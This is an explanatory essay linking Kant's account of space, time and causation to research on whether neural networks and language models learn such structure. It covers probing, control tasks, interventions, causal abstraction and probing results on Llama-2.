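# Can learning systems acquire structured representations of space, time and causation?

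## What structure did Kant find in experience?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that human experience has a structure the senses alone could not supply. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), he claimed that people perceive things in one space and one time, and take the changes they perceive to follow causal rules. He called space and time forms of intuition, meaning the ways a mind orders whatever it perceives rather than things it perceives. He used the term categories for basic concepts such as substance and cause, which he held people need in order to judge that their perceptions are of objects. He argued that all of this structure is a priori, or not derived from experience, because there would be no experience without it.

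A system whose only contact with the world is a stream of signals has to work out from them what objects, places and events there are. No signal is labelled as coming from a table, from a spot three metres to the left, or from something that began an hour ago. Human nerves deliver a similar stream, yet people somehow perceive objects, places and events. Kant wanted to know what a mind must contribute for that to be possible. Researchers can now ask a related question about machines: if a learning system starts with few assumptions about space, time or causes, will it come to represent them anyway?

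Most of the machines in question are neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and puts out another list of numbers. The multipliers usually start out random. During training, a program compares the network's output with the output its builders want and adjusts the multipliers in small steps to narrow the gap, over a great many examples. A language model is a neural network that its builders train mainly to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, without programming in a map or a calendar.

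### Sensation, intuition and concept

*Kant's Views on Space and Time* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) distinguishes Kant's terms "sensation", "intuition" and "concept" with the example of someone baking cookies. She gets flour on her nose, and it itches. The itch is a sensation, which is just a state she is in. Flour caused it, but it does not represent flour or anything else outside her. When she looks at the pile of flour next to the bowl, she has an intuition, which picks out one particular thing at a location relative to her and the bowl. The intuition does not represent the pile *as flour*. For that she needs a concept, a general representation that could apply to many things and that groups this pile with others.

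Kant distinguishes the matter of an intuition from its form. Sensation supplies the matter, such as colour and hardness. The form is the ordering of sensations, which Kant treats separately because whatever orders sensations cannot itself be a sensation. To isolate the form, he starts with the representation of a body and removes what the understanding contributes (substance, force, divisibility), then what sensation contributes (impenetrability, hardness, colour). Extension and shape remain, and these belong to space. Space is the form of what Kant calls outer sense, the perception of things other than oneself, and time is the form of inner sense, a mind's awareness of its own states.

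Kant uses the word "experience" more narrowly than we do in everyday speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* describes several levels of awareness. At the lowest, a creature can tell one thing from another. At a higher level, it is aware of the features that distinguish them, such as one being green and the other red. It has experience in Kant's sense only at the highest level, where it connects perceptions through the categories and so experiences lasting things and their causal relations. A system could do well at the lower levels and badly at the highest.

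### The arguments about space and time

Kant's arguments on this subject are in the part of the *Critique* called the Transcendental Aesthetic, where "aesthetic" means the study of sensibility, not of beauty. He begins by arguing that a person must already represent space to attribute a sensation to something located outside oneself, or to perceive two things as side by side and not merely as different. So nobody could have acquired the representation of space from such perceptions.

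John Locke had proposed almost exactly that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he thought people notice the distance between bodies, add such distances together repeatedly, and so arrive at the idea of a single space as large as they please. If noticing a distance already means placing both bodies in space, then Locke's first step assumes the idea of space he was trying to explain.

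Many comparisons need no such background. The same entry reports Daniel Warren's example of two lights: a person can see that one is brighter without placing both on a scale of all possible brightnesses. Warren suggests on Kant's behalf that distance is different, because representing two things as some way apart requires representing them in a space that contains both. That seems right, but it counts against only one order of learning, in which separate distances come first and space comes afterwards. A learner could still acquire places and the space around them together, little by little, as Henri Poincaré later thought creatures do by moving about.

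Kant makes a similar argument about time. He says that nobody could notice two things happening together, or one after the other, without already representing them in time.

Kant next argues that people can think of space with nothing in it but cannot represent there being no space at all. Similarly, they can think away everything that happens in time, but not time itself. He infers that space and time are conditions of appearances (his word for things as people perceive them) and do not depend on those appearances. The claim that people can think of empty space should not trouble an empiricist much, and the Stanford entry calls it rather weak. The claim that they cannot represent the absence of space is harder to dismiss, because if the idea of space came from experience, as the idea of a horse does, it would be odd that nobody can think space away. But people place things in space at every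 waking moment, and a habit reinforced that often might be impossible to suspend without being necessary in any deeper sense.

Kant then argues that there is only one space. When people talk about many spaces, such as the space in the cupboard and the space in the street, they mean parts of it, and these parts do not come before the whole. Someone can build the concept *human* from concepts such as *rational*, *animate* and *material*, each of which makes sense by itself. Space cannot be built from smaller spaces in this way, because to think of the cupboard's interior is to mark off a region inside a space that already extends beyond it. Kant concludes that the representation of space is an intuition of one individual, not a concept of features that many things share. Likewise, different times are parts of one time.

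The Stanford entry also objects that this argument seems to confuse how space relates to its parts with how the *representation* of space relates to its ingredients. Perhaps people build that representation from other concepts, such as magnitude or infinity, and not from places. But the objection doesn't undermine Kant's starting observation that people treat any two places, however they learned of them, as lying at some distance and in some direction from each other.

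Kant adds that people represent space as infinite, with endlessly many places inside it. Endlessly many kinds can fall *under* a concept, but no finite mind could grasp a concept with endlessly many components *inside* it, so he concludes that the representation of space is not a concept. An empiricist can deny that people represent space as infinite and say that they represent it only as going on further than they have looked.

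Kant's last argument came from geometry. He thought it necessarily true that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and that space has only three dimensions, whereas experience could show only that nobody has met an exception so far. He explained the necessity by saying that geometry describes the form of human perception. Of his arguments, this one has held up least well, because physicists no longer think that physical space must be Euclidean. Kant also thought it necessary that time has one dimension and that different times come one after another.

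From this Kant drew the doctrine he called transcendental idealism. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (2004) describes it as the theory that space and time are only forms in which objects appear to people, not properties of objects as they are in themselves. A test on a learning system cannot show whether that doctrine is true. But Kant also says that humans cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. He therefore did not claim that every possible mind has to order its inputs in space, and a machine that ordered them in some other way would not refute him.

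### Lasting things, events and coexistence

A person who can represent things in space and time still needs a way to tell what happened when. Nobody perceives time itself, so a person cannot date perceptions by checking them against it, and the order in which a person perceives things may not be the order in which they happened. Kant therefore argued, in a later part of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that the things people perceive must determine one another's positions in time according to rules. He called these rules the Analogies of Experience, with one each for duration, succession and coexistence.

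Duration requires something that lasts. If everything vanished at each moment and something new began, nothing would have a duration, and the moment before a thing started could not be attached to anything. A change must therefore happen to something that exists both before and after it. Kant tells of a philosopher who was asked how much smoke weighs. The man answered that it weighs as much as the wood minus the ashes, taking for granted that fire alters matter without destroying any of it. If substances could really come into being and pass away, Kant says, events would belong to two separate streams of time, which he thought absurd. His conclusion seems to go beyond his premises, because noticing a change requires only something that outlasts that change, while Kant concludes that a fixed quantity of substance outlasts every change.

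In the *Second Analogy*, Kant illustrates succession with a house and a ship. A person looking at a house cannot take it all in at once, so she perceives the roof, then the windows, then the basement. Nobody concludes from this that the roof existed before the basement. When she watches a ship drift downstream, her perceptions also come one after another, but this time she concludes that the ship was higher up before it was lower down.

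The records of the house and the ship are both lists of perceptions in the order they arrived, but they differ in what other orders the observer could have had. She could have viewed the house from basement to roof, or from left to right. Three views of the same standing house can come in any of six orders, while three views of the ship's passage can come in only one. If she had seen the ship lower down first and higher up afterwards, she would have been watching a different event, a ship going upstream. Kant's example allows for ships that go upstream. It requires only that the observer can choose the order in which she sees the parts of the house, while the ship's movement determines the order in which she sees its positions.

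Since the stream itself does not contain this difference, Kant thinks the observer must supply a rule. To perceive an event at all, she must take something in the earlier state to have made the later state necessary. That is the concept of cause, so every event that anyone can experience has a cause. The current, rather than the ship's earlier position, causes its later position. Kant requires only that the situation before the event contain *some* condition from which the event follows by a rule.

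Kant's argument has a gap. Given that the ship moved downstream, the perceptions of its movement had to come in the order they did, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. The first necessity concerns how perceptions depend on an event, and the second concerns how an event depends on what came before it. Kant moves from one to the other rather quickly. The problem he found remains, however, because the order in which perceptions arrive is not enough to distinguish the stationary house from the moving ship, so something else must.

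Kant also discusses causes that act at the same time as their effects. A hot stove exists together with the warm room around it, as does a lead ball with the hollow it makes in a cushion. The cause can still be distinguished from the effect because the dependence runs only one way. Placing the ball on a smooth cushion produces a hollow, but a hollow already in the cushion doesn't produce a ball. Kant describes this as a matter of the order of time rather than its lapse, but the example relies on what would happen if someone changed the ball or the hollow.

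Kant's example of coexistence is the earth and the moon. A person can look at them in either order, so she says that both exist at once. But she never perceives that they coexist, because she does not perceive the earth while she looks at the moon. If the two were completely cut off from each other, she could not tell whether one followed the other or they existed at the same time. Kant concludes that things people can know to coexist must act on each other, directly or through something in between. The light that travels between the eye and the heavenly bodies is one such link. He sums up the three Analogies as the claim that all appearances lie in one nature.

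### Hume's rival account

Kant wrote much of this with David Hume in mind. Hume, a Scottish philosopher, had argued that people feel causal necessity rather than find it in things. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he starts from the principle that every idea copies some earlier impression, and looks for the impression behind the idea of a necessary connection. However carefully a person watches a single collision between two billiard balls, she sees only one ball's motion followed by the other's, with no tie between them.

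Hume thinks people learn what their will can do the way they learn everything else, by seeing what follows what. The idea of causation therefore doesn't come from the feeling of moving one's own arm. A man whose arm has just become paralysed feels the same command over it as a healthy man when he tries to move it, and finds out only by trying that nothing happens.

After many collisions, nothing new has appeared in the balls, but the observer has acquired a habit of expecting the second motion when she sees the first. Hume's earlier book, *A Treatise of Human Nature*, identifies this habit as the missing impression. The commentary *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains that repetition produces a new impression, a felt push of the mind from one idea to its usual companion, and that the idea of necessity is a copy of this push.

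Kant credited Hume with interrupting his "dogmatic slumber". In his reply, which Graciela De Pierris and Michael Friedman trace in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), Kant used the example of the sun and a warm body. "When the sun shines on a body for long enough, it becomes warm" is a report of a perceived sequence, while "The sun causes the warmth" is a claim meant to hold for everyone at all times. Kant held that no number of observed sequences could turn the first into the second, and that a concept of cause derived only from repetition would be as contingent as the repetitions. Hume could have accepted this, since it is close to his own conclusion.

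Kant's examples of the house and the ship are harder for Hume to explain. Hume starts with one event regularly following another, whereas Kant asks how anyone comes to perceive events in the first place. Someone who always looks at houses from the top down will perceive a roof and then a basement every time, yet she does not come to think that roofs turn into basements. A follower of Hume can reply that real people also look from the bottom up and walk round the back, and that over many such occasions they learn which orders of perception can vary and which are fixed. If that answer works, then a learner with enough variety in its inputs, or some control over them, could learn the distinction that Kant thought it had to have from the start.

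### Innate, learned, or presupposed

Kant held that experience presupposes space, time and causation, meaning that nothing would count as experience of objects without them. An innate structure is present at birth, or in a machine before any training, while a learned one comes from experience or data. Kant's claim does not by itself imply when a person or machine first has these structures, so his disagreement with Hume is not quite about whether people are born with them. The rules of chess are a rough comparison. Every player has to learn them, but no movement of a piece of wood is a bishop's move without them.

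The Stanford entry on space and time points out that Kant did not embrace innate ideas. He allowed that people come to have a *clear* concept of cause only after using it for a while. But he went further than the chess comparison does. He thought the structure could not come from experience, because there is no experience until the structure is in place, and that people can extract these concepts from experience only because they have put them into it. Whether a network that acquires such structure in training would count against this claim is a separate dispute.

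Interpreters disagree about what Kant meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on how to characterise his conception of space and time. Scholars also dispute whether a person needs concepts to perceive an objective world or only to make judgments about it. On causation, De Pierris and Friedman report disagreement about both what Kant's answer to Hume is and whether it succeeds. Lewis White Beck, whose view they describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality*, separated "every event has some cause" from "the same cause always has the same effect" and held that the Second Analogy defends only the former. Vatansever (2018) describes a related dispute. Gerd Buchdahl read Kant as answering only Hume's doubt about causation, while Friedman thinks he was also answering the problem of induction, the question of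 what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. On Beck's reading, it would be enough for a machine to treat each event as depending on something before it, while on Friedman's it would need laws that carry over to new cases.

### Marks that a study could look for

Even so, Kant's arguments are detailed enough to give researchers a list of features to check for. A system with all of them might still lack experience in Kant's sense, and the list applies regardless of where the structure came from.

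1. Relations of distance and direction, and not mere labels. A system might file Paris and Lyon as two French cities and have nothing more. To represent them in space it needs something from which it follows how far apart they are and which one lies to the north.
2. One common space and one time. Any two places should stand in some relation, including pairs that the system never met together, and the same goes for any two dates. A separate little map for each topic would fall short of this.
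3. The order of events, told apart from the order of inputs. A story can mention the funeral before the illness, just as an eye can reach the basement before the roof. The system should arrive at the same sequence of events from either telling.
4. Lasting objects. A thing that goes out of view, or that the text stops mentioning for a while, should keep its place in the representation, and a change of colour or position should register as a change in that same thing.
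5. Rules that settle what would follow a change. Expecting the second ball to move after the first is Hume's habit. A causal rule also covers what would happen if somebody stopped the first ball, and it runs one way only, from the lead ball to the hollow.
6. All of these joined in one world. The object that has a position in the common space should be the same one that has a history in the common time and that acts on its neighbours, so that if it moves, whatever depends on its position changes too.

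## How can one tell what a trained network represents?

Researchers can test for features like these in a trained network in four ways. They can try to read a property of the world, such as the latitude of a city, from the network's activations, which are the lists of numbers that its layers compute for a given input. They can compare the result with controls to see whether the reading would have succeeded anyway. They can change the activations and see how the output changes. And they can test the network on cases unlike its training data. The tests get stronger in roughly that order, but most claims about what language models represent rely on the first and weakest, as Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models*.

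### Reading out a property with a probe

To find out whether a language model represents where places are, a researcher starts with a list of places and their latitudes. She gives the network each name, records the activations at one layer, and fits a probe, a simple model that predicts latitude from those activations. Only the probe learns, while the network's weights stay fixed. She then tests the probe on places she left out of the fitting.

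A common choice of probe for a quantity like latitude is ridge regression. If aᵢ is the list of activations for place i, the probe predicts the latitude

ŷᵢ = b + w · aᵢ

where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and the dot means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results". Ridge regression picks the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w · aᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

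Here yᵢ is the true latitude, so the first part adds up the squared errors. The second part is λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the researcher first shifts the activations and latitudes so that each averages zero, b is zero and the solution is w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where A is a matrix with one row of activations per place, y is the list of latitudes and I is the identity matrix.

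The penalty matters because a single layer may give thousands of numbers for each name. Without the penalty, a probe with more weights than training places could usually fit those places perfectly and still be useless on new ones. Researchers choose λ by trying many values within the training set.

The probe also has to be simple for us to learn much about the network from the result. Andreas (2024) explains in the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models* that if the probe were itself a deep neural network, its success might only show that the probe had learned to do the task.

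The usual score for such a probe is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score.

A high R-squared can be misleading. Suppose the list has equally many places in each of three countries, whose mean latitudes are 10, 40 and 60 degrees, and that latitudes within each country have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The variance between countries is about 422 and the variance within them is 9, so the total is about 431. A probe that picks up only which country a place is in, and predicts that country's mean latitude, would put the country's northernmost and southernmost towns at the same latitude. Its average squared error would still be only 9, giving an R-squared of 1 − 9/431, or about 0.98.

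The latitude of real places can also be predicted well from their country alone. Barenholtz took a published set of 39,585 places around the world and predicted each one's latitude from the average for its true country, without using a language model, and got an R-squared of 0.96.

R-squared barely reflects how well a probe predicts latitude within countries here. To measure this, one can subtract each country's average true latitude from the true latitudes and its average prediction from the predictions, then compute the correlation between the remainders. This within-group correlation is 1 if the predictions line up perfectly with the true positions inside countries. Barenholtz counts it as 0 for a predictor that uses only the country, since nothing remains of its predictions after the subtraction. In the three-country example, a probe with a within-group correlation of 0.5 would roughly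 distinguish north from south inside each country, but its R-squared would be only 0.984, compared with 0.979 for a predictor that uses only the country.

### Comparing the probe with controls

The country-only probe may not even show that the network has the three countries in the right order. The network might have only three labels, and the probe could have learned from its training data which latitude goes with each label.

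In 2019, while studying probes for grammar, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this kind of problem, called a control task. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, the network would not have learned to represent them, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorised which label went with each word. A probe is only informative if it does much better on the real task than on the control.

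A control task could reassign the three countries' latitudes, moving the country at 10 degrees to 60, the one at 40 to 10, and the one at 60 to 40. If the network has a separate label for each country, the probe will score 0.98 on these false latitudes too. If the network instead represents only the countries' positions along a single line from south to north, a linear probe can recover the true latitudes but not the scrambled ones.

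As another control, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, suggest replacing the network's layers with a random function and fitting the same kind of probe to its output. If this probe works as well as the original, the information was already easy to extract from the input, and training need not have added anything.

Barenholtz uses static word embeddings as a control for language models. A static word embedding is one fixed vector per word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz represents a name or a whole story by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order. Earlier researchers had told a language model to write stories about a character feeling some emotion without using the word for it or any direct synonym, so that a probe would have to pick up the emotion rather than the word.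 Barenholtz tested stories that another model had written under the same instructions. Stories about grief share a vocabulary even if none of them contains the word "grief", and the averaged vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with about 8 per cent for uniform guessing.

Language models may still have more than word associations. Where a language model beats the static vectors, the gap might come from richer associations or from something other than associations, and Barenholtz says his comparisons can't fully separate the two. But they do show that success on the probe alone isn't enough to establish that a model has more than word associations.

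Even a crude guess can be a useful control. Andreas describes probing for the contents of beakers after a series of written instructions to pour and mix. The probe got about 76 per cent of the beakers right, but guessing that their contents never change gets 63 per cent.

Finally, a researcher can hold out whole groups. If she splits places at random, every country in the test set also appears in the training set, so a probe can score well using only country labels. If she instead leaves out each country in turn, the labels don't help. With only country labels, the probe's best prediction would be the midpoint of the other two countries' latitudes, which is 50 degrees for the country at 10, 35 for the country at 40, and 25 for the country at 60. Its R-squared over all three countries would fall from 0.98 to about −1.2.

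The error for the middle country would be only about 5 degrees, purely because it lies between the others. So it matters which groups the researcher leaves out, and a good result on one of them could be luck. A bad result is not conclusive either, because many different sets of probe weights may fit the training countries equally well. The probe may use a set that fails elsewhere even though the network contains a direction that tracks latitude everywhere.

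### Changing the activations

If a probe passes all these controls, the information is there, but the network might still not use it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents it.

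The same thing can easily happen in a network. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer where a probe can read the state of the world from one part, but later layers take input only from the other. When a layer contains thousands of numbers, it wouldn't be surprising if a weighted sum of them happened to track a simple fact about the world.

To find out, researchers intervene, which means they change the activations and check whether the output changes as it should. Li and colleagues describe an early example from 2017, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons (a single number in the activations) tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held this number at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text, so the later steps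 of the computation depended on it.

A network can use information more in one situation than in another, even when a probe can read that information equally well in both. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave language models a list of the fruits met on a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. The models then saw example pairs in which one fruit lay two steps to the right of the other, and had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a new one. They did this better after worked demonstrations from other grids with the fruits placed differently. Yet in the main models studied, a probe could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without these demonstrations.

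The researchers then removed the few dimensions of the activations from which the probe had recovered the grid. This did more damage than removing equally many random dimensions, and the difference was greater when the models had seen demonstrations. Because traces of the grid may remain in other dimensions and later layers can restore what is missing, the researchers repeatedly retrained the probe and removed what it found. The comparison rules out the possibility that any removal would have done the same harm. As Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out that removing other information relevant to the task would have been just as damaging.

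### Causal abstraction

An intervention on one property shows that the property matters, but researchers often also want to know whether the network's parts fit together like the steps of a simpler procedure. Causal abstraction tests this. The researcher writes down a procedure with named variables, proposes which part of the network plays the role of each variable, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable would have in the procedure.

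Suppose a network answers questions such as "Is Oslo north of Rome?" It might do this by finding each city's latitude and comparing the two. To test this, a researcher also runs the network on "Is Cairo north of Rome?" and records the activations that supposedly hold Cairo's latitude. She then reruns the Oslo question, replacing Oslo's latitude activations with Cairo's. If the network works as hypothesized, its answer should switch from yes to no. She repeats this with many pairs of questions. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the prediction.

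Stated generally, the network and the procedure have to satisfy

translate(run the network with the change) = run the procedure with translate(the change)

where "translate" turns states of the network, and changes to them, into states of the procedure and changes to those. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not say *where* in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own block of the network's numbers, with no overlap.

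Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and a single neuron often helps represent several variables. Researchers therefore first apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activations and then look for separate blocks in the result. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which combine the activations in weighted sums.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any procedure under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations at each layer then determine the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable in the procedure from them. Another is, roughly, that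 the later layers can produce any output if they get the right activations, so the map can also turn each change to a variable into activations that give the required answer. The map then performs computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

This happens in experiments too. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With non-linear maps, they reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

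Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction is reasonable only if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support, reporting that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model in which a variable that affects the output is stored non-linearly. However, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store variables this way. Since most researchers have searched with linear tools, their failure to find non-linear variables in large models is not strong evidence that there are none.

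Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the researcher was looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. So researchers can't avoid the problem just by using the most restricted map.

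A more promising reply treats the complexity of the map as part of the result. Sutter and colleagues found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that training adds something to the network, even though a complex enough map gives a match from the start. An interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the accuracy that the same kind of map achieves on an untrained copy of the network.

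### Behaviour on unfamiliar cases

Researchers can test a network's behaviour without a probe or an alignment map, but good behaviour on familiar cases is weak evidence of what the network represents. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be odd to say such a program has a model of the game. A table is useless for any case it doesn't contain, so researchers look for cases that the training data could not have covered.

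In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes two systems whose weaknesses such cases revealed. One network classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and did well on photographs like those it was trained on. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because malignant lesions in the training set were more often photographed with one. Another had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bat a ball at bricks. Its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle up or down by a few pixels.

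It is hard to know which cases are unfamiliar to a language model, because its training data includes so much of the internet. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, did about as well as nine-year-old children on puzzles about what a person with a false belief will do. GPT-3 did much worse after small changes to the puzzles, even though they still required the same kind of inference, so someone who had seen only the original results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

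Millière and Buckner point out that a network could have a sound representation and still fail for some other reason, just as a person who knows the grammar of her language can make slips of the tongue. Behaviour on unfamiliar cases is the strongest test of whether a network can do something in general, but when the network fails, researchers have to go back to probes and interventions to find out why.

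### What counts as a world model

Researchers often put the question of this section by asking whether a network has a "world model", and they have meant quite different things by it. Li and colleagues offer a definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera, α, turns the room into an image, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations. A simple function g (in effect a probe) then turns the activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if, for every state w of the room,

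φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

where φ(w) is the position on the floor plan that a person would get by looking at the room itself. Both g and φ have to be simple, since otherwise almost anything would qualify.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could have extracted it directly from the input. This excludes more cases than one might expect, because a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that a long enough series of measurements of a single quantity usually contains a (smoothly distorted) copy of the whole system behind it. For example, the state of a swinging pendulum consists of its angle and its speed, and five successive readings of one suitable quantity are generally enough to determine both. A researcher who found such a copy inside a network might credit the network with something already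 in the data.

Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if it can't be read off the output by a simple function either. This excludes trivial cases, such as a network that represents its position because it was trained to report it. A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output, such as which way the robot turns, depends on it in a regular way. It is *local* if these conditions hold only in some situations. They suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

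This definition covers the state of a world but not how that state changes. Andreas distinguishes kinds of model by the questions they can be used to answer, with the solar system as his example. A *map* of the planets shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is, but not where either will be in three weeks. Predicting their positions requires something like an *orrery*, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits. You can use an orrery to find out when the next eclipse is, but not what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because the orbits are built into it. Answering that question requires a *simulator* that computes the forces between the planets.

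On this scale, a good map and a good timeline would be enough to represent Kant's one space and one time. A network that represents causal rules needs at least some of a simulator's abilities.

In 2024, Andreas thought that language models producing ordinary text fell somewhere between maps and orreries, and that they might go beyond that with tools or room to write out intermediate steps. His example was editing a model's activations so that it outputs Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The edit works but doesn't change the model's answer about who runs Google. Andreas compared this to tearing out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else, and expecting the rest to change.

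## Do language models contain a map of places and a timeline of dates?

A map is the simplest kind of model on Andreas's scale. Researchers have looked for one in language models by probing for the latitude and longitude of places, and they have probed for dates in the same way. The probes often do very well, but people disagree about whether this shows that the models contain a map, because a fair amount of geography can be recovered from text just by counting which words occur together.

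### Geography in word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered a rough map of the United States from ordinary newspapers. They reasoned that journalists tend to mention neighbouring cities in the same contexts. They used latent semantic analysis, which starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses it until each word has a list of 300 numbers. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar lists, even if they never appear in the same paragraph. Counting how often two names share a paragraph would miss many neighbours, since Memphis and Nashville, for example, might never appear together in a given sample.

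Louwerse and Zwaan did this for 50 large American cities, separately for samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from the mid-1990s. A second method arranged the cities on a flat sheet so that those with similar lists lay close together. Neither method used coordinates. When they fitted each sheet to the real map, the correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* notes that methods of this kind have also worked on novels.

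*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the word statistics gave no absolute positions, so they could not distinguish the real map from one with north and south swapped. The map's orientation has to come from outside the text. When researchers use a probe, its training examples provide that information.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and trained probes to predict each city's coordinates from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Every probe did better than one trained on shuffled coordinates, but the average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, so the predictions were accurate only to roughly the right continent. Overall, the language models did no better than Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. The larger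 versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, so the models may have been too small.

### Probing Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated the search with much larger models and about eleven times as many places. They used three of Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion adjustable weights, and six smaller Pythia models. Three of their datasets list places, one each for the whole world, the United States and New York City. The others list historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They recorded the activations at each entry's last token (a word or piece of a word) and fitted a ridge-regression probe at every layer.

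| Dataset | Entries | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, 70B, group in training | Error, 70B, group held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
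| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The scores climb through roughly the first half of a model's layers and then level off. Larger models score higher, and the Llama-2 models score much higher than Pythia. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the amount of training text explains this gap, since Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tried small neural networks as probes, in case the models stored positions in a form that a linear probe could only partly read. These gained little, scoring 0.926 for world places and slightly worse than the linear probe for New York. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name also made little difference. The model evidently computes whatever the probe reads each time it processes the name, even when the prompt doesn't ask for the location. Putting ten random tokens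 before the name lowered the scores more than they expected.

As in the three-country example, an R-squared of 0.91 for the world could come from country labels alone. To address this, Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the test, each time leaving one country out of the probe's training data. They did the same with American states, New York's boroughs, and centuries, decades or years.

The last two columns of the table give the results. A place's error is the share of entries whose predicted positions are closer to the place's true position than its own predicted position is. Random predictions would give 0.5. For world places, the 70-billion-weight model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was missing. This is clearly worse but still far better than chance. Unrelated country labels would not explain the remaining accuracy.

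When a country is left out of their training data, the probes generally put it in the right direction from the middle of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours. They admit that broader labels could also produce the result. If Portugal is left out but the activations for Porto mark it as European, Iberian and Atlantic, a probe trained on Spain and France will put it roughly where it belongs.

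Holding out a borough of New York raised the error more, to 0.43, which is close to chance, so what the probe had learned about positions in the city barely carried over from one borough to another. Holding out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. This looks like better evidence for a timeline than the place results are for a map, though most centuries have a neighbour on each side and vocabulary changes gradually. A probe might therefore place a missing century correctly just because its figures have something in common with those before and after.

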